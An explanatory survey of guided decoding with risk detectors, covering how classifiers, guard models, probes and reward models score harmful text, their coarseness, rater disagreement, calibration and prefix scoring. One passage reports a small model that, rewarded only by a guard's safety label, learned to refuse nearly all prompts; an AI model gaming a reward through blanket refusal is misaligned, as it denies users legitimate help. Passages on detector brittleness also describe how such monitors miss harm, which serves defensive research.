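# Guiding language model decoding with risk detectors, and how coarse and brittle detectors limit it

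## How a language model writes, and where a risk detector can intervene

Guided decoding controls what a language model writes as it writes. A second model, the risk detector, scores how likely the text so far is to be harmful, and that score changes which words come next. The first model is called the base model, and its weights are unchanged. Researchers have studied guided decoding since about 2020, at first to reduce insults and slurs and later to reduce many kinds of unsafe answers. The method changes the base model's output only through the detector's score, so the detector's mistakes affect the text.

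### One token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one of these words at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it draws "all", the model uses the longer text to compute new probabilities of 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your" and 0.04 for "our". The program repeats this process until it draws a special marker that ends the answer.

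A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The prompt and the answer so far make up the prefix. In ordinary generation, the model doesn't revise a token after drawing it, and every later token depends on it, so changing one early token can change the rest of the answer.

Operators already adjust these probabilities for reasons unrelated to harm, usually with temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example in which a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Guided decoding also adjusts the probabilities before the draw, but it bases the adjustment on the detector's assessment of the text.

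### The detector and its two kinds of error

Most risk detectors are classifiers trained on examples that people labelled as harmful or harmless. The most common one in this literature is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the score is the classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A crude but trivial insult can therefore score higher than a politely worded threat.

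To act on a score, a system usually needs a threshold, and 0.5 is a common choice. Harmless text that scores above the threshold is a false alarm, and harmful text that scores below it is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Every detector has this tradeoff unless it separates harmful from harmless text perfectly.

Coarseness and brittleness in the detector make the trade worse. A detector is coarse when its few categories, or its single score, group together cases that should be treated differently. The crudest detector is a list of forbidden words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives the standard example of a block on "kill" that also blocks a doctor's sentence about killing cancer cells. A detector is brittle when its accuracy falls because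 a text's wording, language, length or source differs from its training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which Perspective gave an English insult 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the first and miss the second.

### Four places to intervene

In an example from Surana and colleagues, a model may complete the prompt "The men started to" with "fight and kill each other". A detector can intervene at four points.

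The earliest point to intervene is before the next token is chosen. The detector scores the prefix with each candidate attached ("The men started to fight", "The men started to sing"), and the program lowers the probability of the riskier candidates and samples from the adjusted probabilities. This is called reweighting, and the steering strength sets how much the detector's score counts relative to the base model's own probabilities. The detector has to judge sentence fragments and score many candidates at every step, so an answer of 200 tokens with ten candidates per token requires 2,000 scores. Because reweighting depends on the differences between candidates' scores, an error that raises them all equally usually cancels out and does no damage. But if the detector overstates the risk of "fight" alone, it will push the word out of a story about boxing.

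The program can also draw a token as usual and then decide whether to keep it. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) draw a batch of candidates from the base model and keep the first whose prefix value reaches a threshold. The prefix value is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model continues from that point. If no candidate passes, the program takes the one with the highest value. Other methods redraw a passage at a time. With this kind of filtering, the detector still has to judge unfinished text, but it only has to place each candidate on the correct side of the threshold. A scoring error that makes no difference for a plainly safe token can change the decision for a token near the threshold. Overstating every risk equally would not affect reweighting, but it can make a filter reject many good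 tokens.

A third option is to leave the generation process unchanged and select among finished answers. In best-of-n, the base model writes n complete answers and the system keeps the one the detector scores best. The detector scores whole texts, which are closer to what most classifiers were trained on, and only the order of its scores affects the choice. Welbl and colleagues tested a version that saves computation by stopping early. It draws up to four continuations, returns the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and otherwise returns the lowest-scoring of the four. If every candidate is bad, the system still returns the least bad one. The reader also has to wait while the system writes and scores the alternatives.

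Finally, the system can halt. The detector scores the prompt, the answer in progress or the finished answer, and the system blocks it if the score is too high. This requires the fewest scores but the most reliable threshold, because a single false alarm blocks the entire answer. Einbinder and colleagues note that such a gate does not determine what the model should write instead. The operator has to supply a refusal or send the prompt to another system.

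Some methods intervene deeper in the base model. PPLM, an early technique, uses a classifier's gradients (the directions in which its score would change fastest) to alter the model's internal activations. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) instead gradually shifts the numerical representation of the prompt until the completion scores below 0.5. Both methods depend on a detector as much as the four approaches above do.

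### Why steer during generation

Developers can instead train the model to behave better, and most do that first. But training is expensive, and Einbinder and colleagues note that it can also reduce general capabilities and undo existing alignment. Developers must also repeat it whenever the objective or the base model changes. Steering does not change the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes all steering methods as control of a frozen model at decode time.

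The steering strength can also be changed without retraining the model. Saglam and Kalogerias tested RAD, a reweighting method, on GPT-2 Large with prompts chosen because they are hard to continue without toxic text. They took the highest toxicity score among three continuations of each prompt and averaged it over the prompts. The average was 0.59 without steering, 0.21 at a steering strength of 50, and 0.13 at 100. Raising the strength had little effect on SASA, a related method, whose average stayed at about 0.58 across the same range. The experiment used a temperature of 0.1, at which a single token often holds nearly all the probability, and SASA's adjustments were too small to shift that probability to other tokens.

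The third attraction is independence from the developer. Someone who downloads a model can steer it without its training data or a training budget. The access required depends on the intervention. Best-of-n and halting need only the text, while reweighting needs the token probabilities, which a company selling access to a closed model may not provide. Some detectors are probes, small classifiers that take the base model's internal activations as input, so they need access to the model itself.

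*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) lists the usual complaints about decoding-time methods: extra computation for every answer, some loss of usefulness, and limited transfer from one model to another.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Much of this work goes back to *RealToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and gave the first halves to five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. About 77,000 of these prompts were non-toxic, meaning Perspective scored them below 0.5. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored those too.

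The benchmark reports two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. On the non-toxic prompts, the five models had an expected maximum toxicity between 0.49 and 0.58 and a toxicity probability between 0.44 and 0.60, so roughly half of these prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Some of the prompts with the worst continuations were less harmless than their scores indicated, because they ended at an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a phrase such as "full of".

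The "at least one in 25" measure counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so it gives a higher figure than the rate at which a user would meet toxic text. Surana and colleagues drew one continuation per prompt from the small version of GPT-2 and found that about 4.2 percent were in the toxic range. If every prompt carried that risk, 25 independent draws would produce at least one toxic text 66 percent of the time. Gehman and colleagues measured 48 percent for GPT-2. The gap is probably due partly to the risk being concentrated in certain prompts, though the two groups also used Perspective years apart.

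The first remedies worked unevenly. In the 2020 experiments, banning a list of swearwords and slurs only reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.43, so most of the toxic continuations evidently did not depend on the listed words. PPLM reduced it to 0.17, but took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. Welbl and colleagues' four-draw filter later cut the probability for a different base model from 0.44 to 0.05. They filtered with one classifier and measured with another, which is a fairer test than using one for both.

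These figures are hard to compare across years because Perspective has changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the same benchmark prompts with a later version of the service, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Saglam and Kalogerias reran every method they compared for this reason. This will no longer be possible once the service closes, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says will happen on December 31, 2026.

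Training has meanwhile made models themselves less likely to produce toxic text. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report a toxicity probability of about 20 percent on non-toxic prompts for the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.6 percent for the version trained to follow instructions. On toxic prompts, the instruction-trained version still scored 63 percent. They describe their measure as an average score rather than a count of prompts, so these figures can be compared with each other but not with those for the models of 2020.

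### Measuring what steering does to the text

A steered model that produced only "the the the" would do very well on both toxicity measures. Researchers therefore also check whether the text still reads like language, and the usual stand-in for fluency is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigns probability P, it is

perplexity = P^(−1/n)

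In the example from the start of this section, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and a perplexity of 1.7. The odder "all our" has probability 0.44 × 0.04 and a perplexity of 7.5. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable but not necessarily better, because a model that always picks the most likely token writes generic and often repetitive prose, as *Large Language Models* notes. Perplexities are also hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. In the RAD experiment above, the base model's continuations had a perplexity of 4.1, which rose to 5.5 at a steering strength of 50 and to 7.2 at 100.

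KL divergence measures something else: how far steering has moved the model's probabilities from where they were. If p(w) is the base model's probability for token w and q(w) the steered one, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) · log(q(w) / p(w))

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when nothing has changed. Suppose a detector rules out "that" after "So long and thanks for". The other tokens share its 0.08 in proportion, and the divergence is −log(0.92), or about 0.08. Ruling out "all", which held 0.44, costs 0.58. Forbidding a likely word is a much bigger intervention than forbidding an unlikely one, and KL divergence puts a number on the difference.

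For best-of-n, papers commonly give the divergence as log(n) − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for four answers and keeps growing with n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller. In one of its examples, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many answers the model writes.

Neither measure shows whether a change was needed. A large divergence is desirable if the base model was about to write a threat, but it only makes the answer worse if the model was about to write a recipe. Einbinder and colleagues therefore separately count unnecessary interventions, which are changes to answers that would have been safe without the detector. Readers can't spot these false alarms because they never see the original answer.

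## What a risk detector measures and why its score is coarse

Judging whether an intervention was unnecessary requires deciding which answers were safe. A detector learns this from the labels in its training data, which were assigned by people or, increasingly, by other language models. Its score is only as informative as those labels, and reducing a reader's opinion to a number from 0 to 1 loses much of the information in it.

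### From readers' votes to a number

Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for raters accepted either one alone, so a blunt remark that would drive nobody away could enter the training data as toxic.

Several raters' votes then become one number. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes this process for Jigsaw's public Civil Comments data, where 3 to 10 people rated most comments. If 7 out of 10 call a comment toxic, a model trained on the data should predict 0.7. The fraction shows how many people objected but not how strongly. Suppose five raters use a scale from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and a rating of 2 or more counts as a vote for "toxic". A comment rated 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and one rated 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 both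 score 0.4, although the first sharply divided the raters and the second struck all of them as somewhat unpleasant.

People often disagree about how toxic a comment is. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale, with five people rating each comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15 percent of comments. The researchers had picked more comments from the range where people disagree, so a random sample would show less disagreement. Raters disagreed even more about why a comment was toxic. They could tick insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexual harassment. In only 0.4 percent of the comments that all five found toxic did all five tick the same boxes. The median group of raters had a Fleiss' kappa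 of 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The label also depends on who rates the comment, so a different pool of raters would have produced a different detector. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.84 times as high for raters to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was unimportant.

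Many datasets discard the fraction as well and keep only the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined this at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a dataset with three raters per post. The results suggest that models trained on majority labels are overconfident on the posts that divided the raters. However, a 2–1 split may only mean that one rater misread the post. The paper hypothesizes that safety classifiers have the same problem but does not test this.

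Language models used as labellers also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several on BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of prompts and answers, and found that any two gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 percent of the samples. Earlier work had found more disagreement among human raters.

The last step is the threshold. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 for Perspective and Kumar and colleagues used 0.75, and Hartmann and colleagues describe the choice in practice as an undocumented decision that each study makes for itself. A more systematic method is to label a small sample under the operator's own rules, try every threshold on it, and keep the one with the highest F1 score:

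F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags. F1 does not count harmless text that the detector correctly passes, so it can favour very strict settings. Kumar and colleagues found that the threshold with the highest F1 was zero for 21.6 percent of participants, which means flagging every comment.

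### What a score of 0.7 means

A Perspective score is usually read as the share of people who would judge a text toxic, because of how the labels were made. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets a score of 0.8 as around 80 percent of users, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets 0.7 as 7 people out of 10. On this reading, a text that scores 0.7 would be judged toxic by more people than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily worse.

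Even this reading is probably too generous. Gehman and colleagues defended it in 2020 on the ground that Jigsaw calibrates the scores with isotonic regression, a procedure that rescales raw scores, without changing their order, until they match observed frequencies. But the frequencies have to come from somewhere. Hartmann and colleagues cite Jigsaw's own documentation, according to which the reference set is half toxic and half non-toxic, and no ordinary stream of text looks like that. If a score s is correct for an even mix, and a share π of the texts in actual use is toxic, then the probability that a text with this score is toxic is

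sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

When 4 percent of texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 corresponds to about a 9 percent probability that a text is toxic. The score would have to reach 0.96 for that probability to be 50 percent. The formula assumes that toxic texts look alike in both settings, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap between score and probability.

In Kumar and colleagues' ratings, about half of the comments that Perspective scored above 0.9 had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse, as did 37 percent of those scored between 0.8 and 0.9. These shares are lower than the scores partly because "slightly toxic" didn't count, and partly because Perspective makes errors. It gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every rater found the comment not at all toxic. Comments with higher scores were rated more toxic on average, but the correlation was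 only 0.39. The order of Perspective's scores is therefore more reliable than their exact values, which favours methods such as best-of-n that use only the ranking.

Detectors also rank the same texts differently. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open classifier, and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so the closer match partly reflects shared labels and isn't independent evidence that both measure toxicity well.

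### Four kinds of detector

Comment classifiers such as Perspective score a short text on its own. Perspective returns scores for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity, usually within about 100 milliseconds. It scored only the first 501 characters of its input, roughly a hundred tokens, so the end of a long answer didn't affect the result. Other classifiers are small enough to run without a graphics processor. In *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024) describe a library at IBM with a separate model of about 30 million parameters for each of several harms. They collect labelled examples of each harm and fine-tune a small language model on them. They found almost no existing data for stigma, so they had a larger model write examples and then labelled these by hand.

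A guard model is a full language model fine-tuned to answer a question about safety. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. Its input contains a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories. The score is the probability of that first token, so it too reflects confidence, not severity. Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to provoke failures in models, labelled the 13,997 prompts and answers in the dataset.

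Later guard models use far more data and far less human labelling. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes 1.19 million samples, most of them labelled by a vote among language models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used about 1.26 million records, which its developers generated from a written policy. The model judges only prompts, so it can screen a system's inputs but can't steer its answers.

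Probes take as input the base model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes for each token, rather than the text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The best probes detected such prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the base model's size, using about 0.1 percent of the base model's computation. The paper estimates that a separate classifier a quarter of the base model's size would add about 25 percent. A probe learns only the kind of risk its training labels cover, so one trained on questions about pathogens is unlikely to detect insults.

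Reward models come from a different kind of label. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the model learns a number r for each answer such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so no particular value means "unsafe". An operator can rank answers with such a model but has to work out a threshold separately. The reward also mixes safety with everything else that raters like in an answer.

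| Detector | What it reads | What it returns | Typical size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment classifier | A short text on its own | A score from 0 to 1, sometimes one per attribute | From about 30 million parameters; about 100 milliseconds for a Perspective request |
| Guard model | A list of harm categories and the conversation | "Safe" or "unsafe" with a probability, and the categories violated | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for Qwen3Guard, 7 billion for Llama Guard |
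| Probe | The base model's activations | A score from 0 to 1 | About 0.1 percent of the base model's computation |
| Reward model | A prompt and an answer | A number with no fixed zero point | One pass through a language model for each answer |

A safety label doesn't measure usefulness, and a refusal is nearly always safe, so a model rewarded only for safe labels can score well by refusing. The Qwen team trained a small model by reinforcement learning and rewarded it whenever Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, safe answers rose from 47.5 to 99.7 percent, and refusals from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. When the team combined the guard's label with a reward model for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, 86.5 percent of the answers were safe and only 5.3 percent were refusals.

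### A quotation, an insult and a stereotype

An assistant might write any of these three sentences. The first, in a trial summary, reports that the defendant called a taxi driver an ethnic slur, and spells the word out. The second, in a reply to a user, applies the same slur to that user. The third, in hiring advice, describes an ethnic group as "lovely people, but I wouldn't put one in charge of the accounts".

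A comment classifier might score the court report 0.85, the insult 0.95 and the hiring advice 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first two and allow the third. The court report's score doesn't reflect that the word is somebody else's, that the assistant is reporting it as an offence, or that the user asked for a summary of the trial. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites an earlier error analysis in which mentions of toxic phrases formed a recognisable class of false alarms. One example was a comment by somebody who had deleted a hateful remark and quoted it to explain why.

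The insult's score of 0.95 is less misleading, but it doesn't identify the target or distinguish an attack from banter between friends who both belong to the group. Because the detector measures rudeness, its score for the stereotype leaves out nearly everything that matters. The sentence contains no rude words, and its harm lies in what it claims about a group and what an employer might do after reading it.

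A written list of categories gives limited help. Llama Guard's category "Violence & Hate" covers statements that contain slurs, so on a literal reading it can include the court report. Qwen3Guard's category "Unethical Acts" covers insults, threats, hate speech, stereotypes and defamation, so it includes both the insult and the hiring advice. IBM's separate detectors for explicit hate and for stigma would separate those two, but the explicit-hate detector would still have to distinguish the court report from the insult.

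### What finer resolution buys

Separate scores for each category let an operator be strict about threats and relaxed about swearing. Many systems lose this benefit by merging the scores. Inan and colleagues took the highest category score as the overall score so that they could compare services with different category lists. A text with 0.6 for threat and 0.1 for profanity then gets the same overall score as a text with the two figures swapped. Narrow categories also need their own examples, and rare harms have few. Llama Guard's dataset has 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm, and a quarter of the data was set aside for evaluation.

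HaloGuard's developers generated training examples to make up for the shortage. Their policy has 2,940 subcategories, compared with the 9 to 14 categories they count in earlier open guard models. For every harmful subcategory, they generated matching harmless prompts with the same subject and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the words alone wouldn't reveal the label. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version flagged 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones. When the developers reviewed the failures, they found that most of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. Although the training data contains fine distinctions, the model still outputs only a verdict and a category.

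Qwen3Guard adds a middle class called "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. Because few labelled examples of this class existed, the Qwen team split the training data in two, trained a strict and a permissive model on one half, and ran both on the other. The team labelled text controversial when the two models classified it differently. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

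The gain depends on picking the right mode. On ToxicChat, a benchmark with permissive labels, the 4-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 80.9 out of 100 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode, compared with 71.1 for a version without the middle class. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, strict mode scored 90.9, loose mode 75.3 and the two-class version 86.1. Both benchmarks consist of prompts. On answers, which matter more for guided decoding, the better mode gained 2.1 points on one benchmark and 0.6 on another, and lost 0.7 on a third. The largest gain on answers was 5.4 points, on a test set that included other models' written-out reasoning.

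*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, uses five levels. The lowest and highest require the judge models to be unanimous, and the three between them record disagreement. Like Qwen3Guard's middle class, these levels measure how contested a text is. A petty insult that every judge flags would sit at the same level as instructions for a bomb. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a detector that scores risk itself from 0 to 100, and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. If the scores follow that scale, an operator can change policy without training a new detector.

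A detector can also abstain. Achintalwar and colleagues found their implicit-hate detector overconfident, and users of an internal IBM trial complained of false alarms. The researchers added a calibration step that returns every label compatible with the text, which may be "implicit hate", "not hate" or both, and the detector abstains when both fit. F1 improved by 3 percent on the remaining texts. A human moderator can decide the cases where the detector abstains, but during decoding the program must still choose the next token.

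None of these schemes accounts for differences in what readers want. When Kumar and colleagues gave each participant a personal threshold on Perspective's score, accuracy at predicting which comments that person wanted removed rose from 0.37 to 0.68. This overstates the benefit because the common threshold, chosen by F1, was a poor baseline. Only 35 percent of the comments it flagged were ones the participant wanted removed, so flagging nothing would have been more accurate. Thresholds for whole groups helped much less. The best of them, by age, reached 0.44, and thresholds by political attitude or LGBTQ+ status brought no gain.

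*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a classifier to steer an unchanged base model according to each user's six sensitivities, one for each dimension of toxicity. Steering reduced the error between the toxicity of the output and the user's preferences by 15 to 21 percent, and kept accuracy on general-knowledge questions within 0.7 percentage points of the unsteered model's. Because the six sensitivities stay separate, a user who minds threats but not swearing can get fewer threats without losing the swearing, which isn't possible with a single personal threshold.

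The remaining approach is to give the detector more context. "Yes, two at a time is fine" could answer a question about vitamin tablets or one about sleeping pills, and a comment classifier sees only the answer. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found in controlled experiments that context significantly changes people's judgements of toxicity, so labels for isolated comments miss its effect. Llama Guard reads the question and the answer together, and the user's request gives it reason to treat the slur in the court report as a quotation. The Qwen team also found that benchmarks conflict less about answers than about prompts. They suspect that some benchmarks count borderline questions as safe, on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others count them as unsafe.

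Context doesn't help when the written definition is coarse. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, any reply to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm is inappropriate if it lacks links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. An operator who disagrees can rewrite that line and give the model the revised guidelines without retraining it. Inan and colleagues report some success with this approach. Hartmann and colleagues observe that it lets whoever writes the prompt define harm.

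## Judging text that is not finished

A detector that guides decoding has to score unfinished text, such as a question followed by the first forty tokens of a reply. Most detectors learn only from complete texts, and that training doesn't determine what score a fragment should get.

### The value of a prefix

Suppose a user asks about cleaning products, and the base model has so far written "If you mix bleach with ammonia, you". These words are harmless. The model might go on to warn the user about the toxic gas, or it might explain how to use the gas on a neighbour. The prefix value V, the chance that the finished answer will be safe, is a sum over all possible endings:

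V(prefix) = Σ p(ending | prefix) · S(prefix + ending)

Here p is the probability that the base model writes a given ending, and S is 1 if the finished answer is safe and 0 if it is harmful. If the base model ends this answer safely 90 times in 100, V is 0.9.

A detector can instead estimate whether the text is harmful so far. The two approaches can differ at the next token. Suppose the model writes "will" with probability 0.75 and "can" with probability 0.25. Every ending after "will" is a warning and therefore safe, but only 60 percent of the endings after "can" are safe. The longer prefixes then have values of 1 and 0.6, and their weighted average is again 0.9. Neither contains any harm yet, so a detector of present harm cannot distinguish them. The prefix value favours "will" at a point where changing one word is still enough to avoid the bad ending.

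A detector can also make the opposite mistake. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that stops an answer at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose", although the answer is about preventing overdoses. The text looks bad so far, but its prefix value is high.

V depends on the base model as well as the prefix. A carefully trained model might finish the bleach sentence safely 99 times in 100, while a raw model might do so 70 times, so a value learned from one model can be wrong for another.

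V is the more useful quantity for choosing the next token. The choice is less clear for halting, because only text that reaches the user does harm. If a system halts at every prefix with a value of 0.4, two in five of the answers it stops would have ended safely.

### Why a whole-text score may not fit a prefix

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished answers can give any scores to prefixes, or unfinished answers, because training fits only the differences between the rewards of finished answers. Two reward models can therefore fit the raters' choices equally well and disagree about every prefix.

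Their example is a reward model that scores every prefix as zero and gives the proper reward only to the finished answer. It ranks finished answers correctly, so it would work well for best-of-n, but it is useless for reweighting because all the candidates score zero and the base model's probabilities don't change. In an answer of 200 tokens, the program draws the first 199 without any guidance. The last token is usually a full stop or an end marker, so guiding it can't change what the answer says.

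The same reasoning applies to a classifier trained on whole comments. But the theorem concerns what training permits, and classifiers may usually behave much better than that. A network applies the same weights to a fragment as to a whole text, so it will probably react to a slur no matter where the text is cut off.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how whole-answer detectors behave on unfinished answers. They revealed each answer one sentence at a time and counted a safe answer as falsely flagged if the detector flagged it at any point. On StreamSafe, a benchmark they built from answers with written-out reasoning, the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3 on finished answers but falsely flagged 45 percent of the safe ones at some point. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.8 and falsely flagged 59 percent. StreamSafe may be unusually hard, because the reasoning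 can go over a harmful request before the model declines it. On the other four benchmarks, Qwen3Guard falsely flagged between 5 and 20 percent of safe answers.

The same team trained their own detector, SentGuard. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, a version trained only on finished answers caught 61 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences. Adding prefixes to the training data raised this to 89 percent.

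### Training a detector on prefixes

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on every prefix of each labelled text. Each prefix gets the label of the whole text, so the "The" that opens a harmful text counts as a harmful example. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues object in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) that this marks generic openings as unsafe. The problem matters less with enough data, because "The" also opens many harmless texts and the classifier learns what proportion of the texts that open with it are harmful.

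That proportion is a prefix value for the training texts rather than for the base model's answers. If half of the training texts are harmful, the prefix "The" scores about 0.5, even if the base model continues it harmfully only once in a hundred answers. FUDGE therefore assumes that the labelled texts end the way the base model's answers would. It needs no new labels, but it has to score every candidate token at every step.

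Rashid and colleagues' 2024 remedy applies inheritance to pairs of answers. If raters preferred one answer to another, its first i tokens also count as better than the other's first i tokens, for every length i. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that an answer starting with one prefix is preferred to an answer starting with the other. This method also needs no new labels. It assumes that the dataset's continuations of each prefix are representative, but most datasets contain only one or a few continuations of any prefix.

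Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, show how this can fail with only three comparisons. Raters prefer answer A to B, and prefer B to both C and D, so A is the best. A, C and D share an opening that B does not. The shared opening wins one comparison and loses two, so the trained model gives it a one-in-three chance of beating B's opening. Guided decoding then favours B, even though the best answer, A, begins with the shared opening.

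Controlled Decoding, a 2024 method by Mudgal and colleagues, takes the endings from the base model. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the base model continues each prefix, a full-text reward model scores the finished answers, and a second model learns to predict the expected score. If the score is 1 for safe and 0 for harmful, the second model learns V. Developers have to generate and score many continuations, and repeat this for each new base model.

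StreamGuard, the detector in Kavumba and colleagues' paper, learns the expected harmfulness of the finished answer from 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four language models. If the true value is 0.9, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 16), or 0.075, so any single label is rough. Labelling every prefix of a 200-token answer would take 3,200 continuations. To save work, the researchers labelled prefixes densely at the start of longer answers and sparsely after that. Using four models keeps the labels from reflecting one model's tendencies, but it also means they don't exactly match any particular base model.

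Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper objects to expected values in principle. An opening that leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, so it loses to an opening that always leads to 4. Yet only the first opening can lead to the best answer. They argue that the score shouldn't depend on the base model, because the base model's behaviour is what steering is meant to improve. Their alternative scores a prefix by its best possible completion:

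V_best(prefix) = max over next tokens of V_best(prefix + token)

Training the model to satisfy this equation one step at a time avoids searching all possible endings. The method assumes that later steering will find the best ending. That may be reasonable when the reward includes helpfulness, since few openings lead to an excellent answer. But a pure safety score would give almost no guidance, because nearly every opening has some safe ending. Even "To build a bomb, first you must" could continue with "find another website, because I won't help". The expected value, by contrast, ignores any steering still to come, so it becomes less accurate than the best-ending value as the system steers the rest of the answer more reliably.

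Their reward model is also much faster, because one call scores every token in the vocabulary. On a summarisation dataset, each generation took 2.99 seconds, compared with 19.4 seconds for methods that call the reward model separately for each candidate. A model trained on expected values could use the same single-call design.

### Streaming detectors of 2025 and 2026

A streaming detector judges an answer while the base model is writing it. Recent ones were built mainly to halt harmful answers, but their scores could also guide decoding. They differ most in how their developers obtained labels for unfinished text.

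Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies safety at every token. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team looked for the token at which each unsafe training answer becomes unsafe. They cut the answer after every token, had several language models continue each prefix, and used the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard to judge the continued answers. A prefix counted as unsafe if at least 85 percent of its continuations were judged unsafe or controversial. This cut-off agreed well with human annotators in a pilot.

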